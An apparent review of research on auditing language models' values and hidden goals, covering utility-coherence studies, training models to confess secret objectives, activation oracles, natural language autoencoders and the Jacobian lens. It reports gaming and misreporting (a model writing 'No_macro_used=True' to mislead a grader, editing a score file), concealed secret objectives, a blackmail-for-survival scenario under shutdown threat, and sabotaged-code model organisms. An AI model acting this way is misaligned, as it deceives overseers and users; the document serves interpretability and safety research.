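A coherent set of values should also produce consistent choices when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variants of each, three better and three worse. Suppose the outcomes for a polluted river, from worst to best, are that only insects survive, some fish return, or otters breed there again. A model that would choose the fish returning over a new library should also choose the otters breeding over the library.

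The researchers had another model check the ranking of the versions in each set and kept 100 sets of seven. Each tested model then chose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first half the time. A set passed the test against an outcome if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these tests passed. The rate ranged from 10.1% for a base model, which had received no training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

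When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They also tended to choose the better version more often when each version was compared with unrelated outcomes, and how good a version was helped predict choices the researchers had held back. So the models' preferences were not random, but they were often inconsistent.

Coherence also did not always increase with model size. GPT-5.4 passed less often than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6% in GPT-5.4 and from 25.3% to 58.2% in the smallest version, Nano, but GLM-4.5 passed less often with it. Models did worst on personal freedom and religion, and best on human life and other species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data.

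A single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure in the pass rate, even if it comes from one or two of the 20 trials. Yet a model that ignored the content and always answered "A" would get a perfect score, because it would choose every version exactly half the time. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed unusually little from the worst version to the best, so its top ranking may partly reflect low sensitivity to the differences rather than coherence. An auditor should therefore report how much the choices moved as well as how often they moved the wrong way.

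### Whether coherent choices are goals

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models increasingly meet the consistency conditions of expected utility theory and so have value systems in a meaningful sense. They point out that preference cycles were rare and that larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. Together, these results would be surprising if the rankings were only a product of the A-or-B format.

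The experiment with tasks adds some support. More capable models again had fewer cycles, and their choices had at least one consequence, because the models had to do the work. The preference for shorter tedious jobs is also hard to explain as a direct result of training, since companies train models to do such jobs for users. But Wang and colleagues could not test where the preference came from, because they had no access to the models as they were before that training.

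One objection is that fitting a utility function to an AI's choices shows little, because one can be fitted to any fixed list of choices that contains few cycles. Ajayi and colleagues therefore regard the real test as whether the function predicts choices in new cases. Their results are evidence against a single consistent ranking, but they don't rule out a rough one.

A ranking may also reflect a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. These results don't show that the model has all of these politicians' goals. The ranking it gives without such an instruction might similarly describe the assistant it was trained to imitate, or opinions common in its training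 text. The researchers suspect that shared training text explains why the rankings of large models resemble one another. Finding the ranking in a model's activations doesn't show that the goals are the model's own, since a model needs some internal record of what people consider good in order to write about it.

The assistant character might still matter a great deal. If a company always deploys the model as that assistant, users will encounter the assistant's preferences. The objection is more serious for predictions about unusual situations, where the model might start to play a different character.

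The main gap in the evidence is that none of these forced choices put an obstacle in the model's way to see whether it would keep pursuing the outcome it preferred. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and Ackerman (2026) that tried to get better work from models by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. To test whether avoiding tedium is a goal, a researcher could give a model one long, dull job with no alternative and see whether it cuts corners, invents a reason to stop or finishes the job.

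For now, a profile of this kind is best read as a prediction about choices in the format that produced it, because results can change with the format even within one study. When Wang and colleagues let models write about anything, the models chose similar themes, and a language model labeled 84% of the essays "contemplative". When the models could freely use a computer with web access, they did quite different things from one another. For example, Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

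### Training a model to disclose its objective

Profiling takes thousands of questions. Asking a model directly about its goals would be much faster if it answered truthfully, but a model with a hidden objective may deny having one. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to change this in *Spilling the Beans* by training a model to be honest about something much simpler.

The researchers prepared 385 school-level questions in subjects with clear answers and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. They trained GPT-4.1 to give these answers and then, when asked, to say honestly whether each was true. The training examples contained no secret objectives.

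The researchers then gave the model an ordinary job and a secret one, and told it to keep the second confidential. In one test, it had to book flights for visitors but use only American Airlines, although other flights were much cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was.

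The untrained model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model nearly always admitted it when it had one, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases when it didn't. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means perfect detection without false alarms and 0 means the method detects nothing. It was harder to get the model to reveal what the objective was. The researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the untrained model revealed none. On three of the four tasks, these results held up when the researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story.

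Most of the benefit disappeared if the model learned only to admit false answers that someone else had written for it, without also learning to give the false answers itself. The admissions also had to match what the model took to be true. Training it to admit the correct facts on hard questions that it consistently got wrong had little effect on its honesty about objectives.

The training did not stop the model from pursuing its secret objective, and it made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, compared with 72% before. The system prompt contained both the secret objective and the order to conceal it, so a model might confess either because it has become more honest or because it has become worse at following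 such orders. Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause. They recommend new tests in which an honest answer would not break any instruction.

A company could avoid these side effects by leaving its working model unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about the working model's transcripts. This still worked far better than no training, but the copy revealed fewer details, and cover stories now reduced its performance.

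The larger doubt is whether the method would work on an objective that came from training. The model in these experiments could read its secret objective in the prompt, and it reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded. The shopping assistant's habit of favouring supplier A is in its weights, not in a prompt, and the assistant might never have represented that habit in a form it could describe. The medical study gives some reason for concern, since its models misdescribed their own trade-offs without any instruction to conceal them. A more relevant test would train an objective into a model through examples of behaviour, leave it out of every prompt, and compare the model's confession with the trained objective. If the model cannot put its objective into words, making it more honest will not help, and the investigator will have to look for the objective in its behaviour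 or activations.

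## Translating a model's internal activity into words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through successive stages called layers, and each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Nobody can read a goal directly from these numbers. Since 2023, researchers have used other language models to describe them in words, first one neuron at a time and later all the numbers at one point in a text.

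### Describing neurons and features

A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its activation is one number per token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, GPT-4 reads text along with the neuron's activations and writes an explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then uses the explanation to predict the activations. The explanation's score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations.

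Suppose a neuron is active on "bus", "tram" and "ferry", and GPT-4 explains that the neuron responds to public transport. GPT-4 would then predict a high activation on "train" and none on "banana". If the neuron is active on both, the explanation gets a lower score.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or roughly one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation. But some neurons respond to several unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, so no short explanation would fit them.

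Even a perfect explanation of this kind describes only when a neuron is active, not what it does. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active on full stops. Such a neuron might prepare the model to write a capital letter, or it might count sentences. Similarly, a neuron in the shopping assistant that is active on supplier A's name might cause the assistant to recommend A, or it might only help the assistant recognize the name.

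Researchers can study the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A person or a language model has to label each feature from the texts on which it is most active, as with Movva and colleagues' features of human ratings. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that labeling can be difficult and that the features have unpredictable gaps in what they cover.

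### Agents that test their explanations

A label based on a fixed set of examples can easily be too broad or too narrow, so researchers at MIT built agents that choose their own examples. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes one agent investigating an artificial neuron. The agent tries words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car", sees the strongest response to "car", and then tries planes and boats to check whether the neuron responds to all transport. It concludes that the neuron responds to road transport but not to air or sea travel.

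The researchers had built this neuron to respond to ground transport, so they could check the answer. It is part of FIND, a benchmark of functions whose behaviour is known. The agents did better than earlier methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They often missed details where a function was noisy or irregular, probably because they tried too few inputs there.

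A later MIT agent, MAIA, studies models that process images. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated a neuron that was most active on photographs of people in formal clothes and on close-ups of their chins and necks. The neuron might have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA generated and edited pictures to test each possibility, and found that adding a bow tie to a face made the neuron more active. Its descriptions of neurons were often as good as human experts'. But MAIA sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis, so the researchers had a separate copy of its language model summarize the experimental results.

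*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, applies this approach to language models. One part of the system proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on prompts designed to distinguish between them. Another part searches for features worth explaining by writing sets of prompts, linking prompts that produce similar activations, and selecting features that separate the groups and have a coherent meaning. On Google's Gemma 2 models, the system improved on labels written in one attempt and found features specific to particular languages and others relevant to safety.

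These methods describe how one neuron or feature behaves across many texts. An auditor may instead want to know what a model represents at a particular moment, such as when the shopping assistant is about to recommend a product.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle takes a model's activations and a question about them, and outputs an answer in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by training a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

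To use one, an investigator runs the target model on a text and records its activations at one layer. She then writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and her question, such as "What is the assistant trying to get the customer to do?" As the oracle processes this prompt, a program changes its activation at each placeholder, just after the second layer:

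h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the recorded one, and the double bars denote the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the recorded activation but not its length, so the investigator can insert activations from different sources without adjusting the scale each time. The oracle's remaining layers then process the changed activations and produce the answer.

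Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks:

- The oracle answers questions about an assistant's instructions. For example, it receives activations from a conversation in which the assistant had been told to act like a pirate, and has to describe the assistant's tone.
- It answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
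- It predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded passage. This task needs no human labels, so any collection of text can supply examples.

The researchers trained the oracles without any activations from fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training on a narrow set of examples. They still tested whether the oracles could recover information that fine-tuned models had learned but would not reveal.

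In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In a second test, models followed an instruction hidden in code in their prompt, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In a third, models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle beat the earlier white-box methods on all three tests. The best black-box method, which had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is", did better than the oracle on one of the three.

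The oracles were less successful with ordinary facts. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names. When asked for that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Yet the open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. If a model isn't hiding something, asking it may work much better than reading its activations.

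The test closest to finding a goal used models trained to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage dangerous sports. The researchers ran each model and its original version on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle the difference. An auditing agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the training had changed. The agent's average score was 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice but not that the model was misaligned. A higher score may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects. An earlier method scored about the same but needed separate tuning for each task.

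In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training recipe in four ways. The most useful change was to replace the questions about an assistant's instructions with questions about a model's reasoning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the reasoning a target model had written while solving a problem. Sonnet split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. For example, if the first part ends when the model has just added up a column of figures and is about to notice a mistake, a suitable question would be what the model will do next. An oracle could not answer that well just by reconstructing the text so far.

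Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle on text written by the target model instead of web pages, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the inserted activations. On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the original recipe scored 0.244, the new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and all four changes raised it to 0.435. They call the gain in capability marginal but the gain in usability substantial, because the answers became less vague and followed instructions better. The oracles still often make things up. When the target model writes out its reasoning, an investigator can often learn as much by reading that reasoning.

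### How a natural language autoencoder works

The question-answering part of an oracle's training needs questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which avoids this problem. It turns an activation into text, reconstructs the activation from that text, and measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

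An NLA consists of two models, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer takes in a single activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor takes in only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final step that converts their output into the estimate. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

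Training tries to minimize the average squared distance between the two:

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. To judge whether an error is small, the researchers compare it with the variance, which is the error they would get by always guessing the average activation. This gives the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − error / variance

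If the error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.50, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The descriptions remove 70% of the error that guessing the average would leave. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the target model it was copied from never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to the cut. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the target model's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

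The instructions for these summaries ask Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this question is leading and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with headings also remains after the later training. When a description sounds like a report of thoughts, that may be partly because of how Opus 4.5 wrote the original summaries.

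Next comes reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each. The smaller the error, the higher the reward. As an invented example, take an activation from the end of the first line of a rhyming poem:

| Description | Error | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| A text about food | 0.40 | Less likely |
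| A rhyming poem about a hungry animal | 0.30 | Little change |
| A rhyming poem whose next line will end in "rabbit" | 0.20 | More likely |

The reconstructor learns at the same time to rebuild the activation more accurately from these descriptions. A penalty also helps keep the verbalizer's text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs began to write garbled text even as their FVE rose.

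Training rewards only reconstruction, so a description can have a high FVE and still contain false sentences. Descriptions often include made-up details, but they did become more informative during training. In five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation, scores improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly.

NLAs also require a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in 90 hours on newer processors. Reading long transcripts takes a lot of computation too, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every token it describes. Auditors therefore have to choose which passages to examine.

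In return, an NLA can raise possibilities that the investigator had not thought to ask about. The verbalizer also isn't given a question that could bias its output, whereas an oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian might guess yes because the question suggests it.

### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs to examine two Claude models before release. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model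 was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which is strong confirmation because the data exist independently of the NLA. The case concerns the model's processing rather than an unwanted goal. If the descriptions are right, the model was trying to answer in the user's own language but misidentified it.

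In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

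They checked this case with an attribution graph, which estimates how much different features contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from. It doesn't test whether the model intended to deceive the user, which would be more informative about its goals, so that conclusion still depends on the NLA.

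The case most clearly about a goal comes from a training transcript of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to write a script without macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True" in the script. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would mark its work and saw this line as a way to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in its written output. If the descriptions are right, the model put getting a good grade ahead of following the instructions.

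No independent method confirmed this reading. The script is consistent with it, but the line claiming that there were no macros came at the top, so the model could have written that claim sincerely and then broken the rule further down.

The researchers studied a simpler example of the same behaviour in Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but its system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's activation at a single token, the model gave odd numbers more often. Adding a random vector had less effect. In an earlier experiment, the same technique changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse"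 or "house" about half the time.

This shows that what the NLA described influenced the model's choice in the number experiment. The experiment only weakly supports the claim about Mythos Preview, because it used a different model and relied on the NLA's own reconstructor. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of Opus 4.6.

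### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which parts of its internal activity a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, converts an activation into a ranked list of single tokens. It uses a fixed calculation rather than a second language model, which could make up details, but the investigator has to interpret a list of disconnected words.

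The calculation estimates how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J. They multiply an activation h by J and then apply the model's usual method of turning its final activations into a score for every token:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

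W is the table the model itself uses for this last step, norm adjusts the scale, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the computation, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time, which shows that the model was using these patterns to reach its answers.

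The patterns that the lens can read never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but the model's reports depend heavily on them. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of many concepts into a part the lens can read, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped in another item before it answered. When they swapped only the readable part, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

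NLA descriptions can account for 60% to 80% of the variance even though the readable part is so small, because the two figures come from different measures and the reconstructor is itself most of a language model. Given a description of a text, the reconstructor can probably infer much of the remaining activity, such as the grammar, without the verbalizer mentioning it.

Some of what a model knows affects its behaviour without passing through the part of its internal activity that researchers can read. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

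A well-practised habit might bypass the readable part in the same way, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that this could include misaligned behaviour. If thousands of training conversations taught the shopping assistant to favour supplier A, it might do so as automatically as Sonnet 4.5 writes Spanish, and the lens might not reveal the habit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about NLAs, noting that a model may be unable to describe the trigger for a planted behaviour even when other tools can detect the trigger.

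The lens has nevertheless revealed signs of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As the model typed the false numbers, the lens showed the word "manipulation".

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. These words do not show that it wanted to survive, since any careful reader of the emails might think of them. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign of evaluation awareness. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the patterns for words like these, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This change in behaviour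 is better evidence of a hidden tendency than the words "leverage", "threat" and "survival" are.

The clearest comparison is between an unmodified model and a model organism that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" as the model organism began its reply, even when the code looked unremarkable. It showed nothing like this in the unmodified model. An auditor could tell from such words that something was wrong, but not what the model was trying to achieve. If the lens showed "secretly" in the shopping assistant, the auditor would still have to find out that the secret involved supplier A.

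## Checking whether such a translation is true

Suppose an auditor applies an NLA to the shopping assistant just before it recommends a laptop. According to the description, the customer has a budget of £400 and needs the laptop for college, and the assistant is about to steer her towards supplier A. The auditor can check the first two claims by reading the conversation, but not the third, which is the one the auditor cares about. Any of the three could be a confabulation, a fluent claim that is false or that nothing in the activation supports.

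### Comparing the claims with the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked each claim against the text. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Most of the false claims were similarly close to the subject of the text.

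The researchers also compared the descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final description was more likely to be true if it had appeared in earlier ones. They therefore read NLA descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to single details. But recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations contain similar information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat the same mistake.

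*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common unsupported claims are in descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave him three other names. The descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

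These error rates may overstate the problem for an auditor. The judge compared claims only with the text before the activation, so it might count a correct claim about what the model planned to write next as unsupported.

### Testing for hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might begin its description with "perhaps" whenever a customer is angry, and the reconstructor might learn that the word signals anger. The description would then help to rebuild the activation, but a human reader would not learn from it that the customer is angry.

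An investigator can look for such codes by rewording a description without changing its meaning and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much further when they condensed a description to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but those changes also remove information.

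*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A separate language model that had not been trained with the NLA reworded 60 descriptions. The median rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in the description of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. However, about one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and reading the text did not show which ones.

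Rewording an explanation does not expose a code that uses false content. If the verbalizer reports that an angry customer wants a red laptop, and the colour is false, a paraphrase will keep the colour and the reconstructor will still be able to use it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports codes of this kind in a small artificial setting. Dingeto generated texts by filling gaps in a template, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five runs of ordinary training, the NLA developed false wording that its reconstructor relied on.

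Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the original reconstructor with a separately trained one. With the original, 53% to 89% of the claims in the coded positions affected the reconstruction. With the replacement, only 8% to 23% did, while true claims affected it as much as before. An auditor should therefore try a second reconstructor as well as a paraphrase.

### Removing or changing one claim

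If reconstruction depended on truth, removing a true claim from a description would make the rebuilt activation worse, and removing a false one would not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims did more damage on average, but removing false claims that were on topic did more damage than removing unrelated ones. The results varied too much for the researchers to judge individual claims this way.

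A more direct test is to change a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. Dingeto replaced specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA with false ones, one at a time. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 he tested. The real share is probably higher, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a control test, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction stayed good when he paraphrased the descriptions but got much worse when he hid the content words, which suggests that it depended on the gist and hardly at all on particular facts.

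Denamganaï compared true descriptions with false ones. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the NLA's description and eight alternatives into activations, and the NLA's description was compared with each alternative to see which activation was closer to the real one. When the alternatives described other conversations, the NLA's description was closer in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were copies of the NLA's description in which a language model had altered one, two or four claims, the original was closer only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For a single altered claim the figure was 60.2%, and the margin of error included 50%.

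In one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The table shows how much each type of change increases the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, on average.

| Change to the description | Added error |
|---|---|
| One claim altered | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replaced by the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

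Rewording a description without changing its claims therefore hurt the reconstruction about thirty times as much as changing a claim. The reconstructor had trained alongside the verbalizer and could compare its answer with the real activation, so a human auditor who has only the description would probably do no better.

One assumption may have made the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï counted the NLA's description as the true one without checking its claims. But Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model to be unsupported or contradicted. If the original claims in Denamganaï's test were often false too, then both options were false in many of the comparisons, and even a perfect judge of truth could only have guessed. Repeating the test with claims already checked against the conversation would show how much this matters.

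### Editing the description and steering the model

All the checks so far are of the NLA and the text. Steering the target model with an edited description, as in the rhyme and random-number experiments, tests whether the description is related to the model's behaviour. If the description was right about what the model was doing, the output should change as the edit implies.

For the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description from the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Only about half the attempts worked, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

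A failure of this kind doesn't prove the description was wrong. The plan may have had more influence at another layer, or the model may have spread it over several tokens. Replacing the activation outright with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6 but changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Haiku 3.5, the researchers had an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

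Successful steering can also have more than one explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. The random-number experiment avoids this problem because changing "reward" to "penalty" made odd numbers more common without mentioning them.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a weaker reading even of that result. The steering may have worked like adding a sentence to the prompt saying that even numbers now carried a penalty. If so, the experiment shows that such information affects the model's choice, but not that the description correctly reported a belief.

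For the shopping assistant, the auditor could change "recommending A earns a reward" to "recommending A earns a penalty" in the description and see whether the recommendations shift to other suppliers. Changing "supplier A" to "supplier B" would be a poor test, since the name alone might bring B into the answer. The auditor should also try an unrelated edit that changes the activation by the same amount, to check whether any change of that size would have the same effect.

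### Why good reconstruction does not establish truth

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine a description with two claims: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the words alone. Someone could replace the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only if the new wording happened to alter the rebuilt activation, not because the new claim was false.

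They contrast this with an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers hypothesized that an internal feature for Texas led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the feature did, the answer would probably not have changed this way.

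True claims help reconstruction more than false ones, which could be a reason to expect training to favour them. Šekrst and Geld reply that being on topic explains this pattern. True claims about a text are usually on topic, and false claims that were on topic also helped more than unrelated ones. The claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed were all about the text, so their result provides little evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

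Results from training also count against the objection. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the FVE rose.

An NLA can reach a high FVE even when its descriptions are almost entirely implausible. Zhang and Turner found this in an experiment that Denamganaï summarizes. They gave one NLA a warm start on implausible descriptions and another a normal warm start. After full training, their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.70, but a language-model judge found 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

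The FVE is no reason to believe a particular claim about a model's goals, though none of this shows that the claim is false. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, as it did when Anthropic found the faulty training examples behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. Such evidence is hardest to get where auditors most need it, as Šekrst and Geld point out, because nobody has a record of the hidden goals in a model that a company is about to release.

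People's accounts of themselves raise the same difficulty. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the faces before asking for reasons. Many participants gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers could tell these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice.

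### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

Some researchers have tried to change what training rewards. Ordinary NLA training compares the real activation with a single rebuilt one, so the reconstructor does best by producing the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four, so the verbalizer gets no reward for ruling them out.

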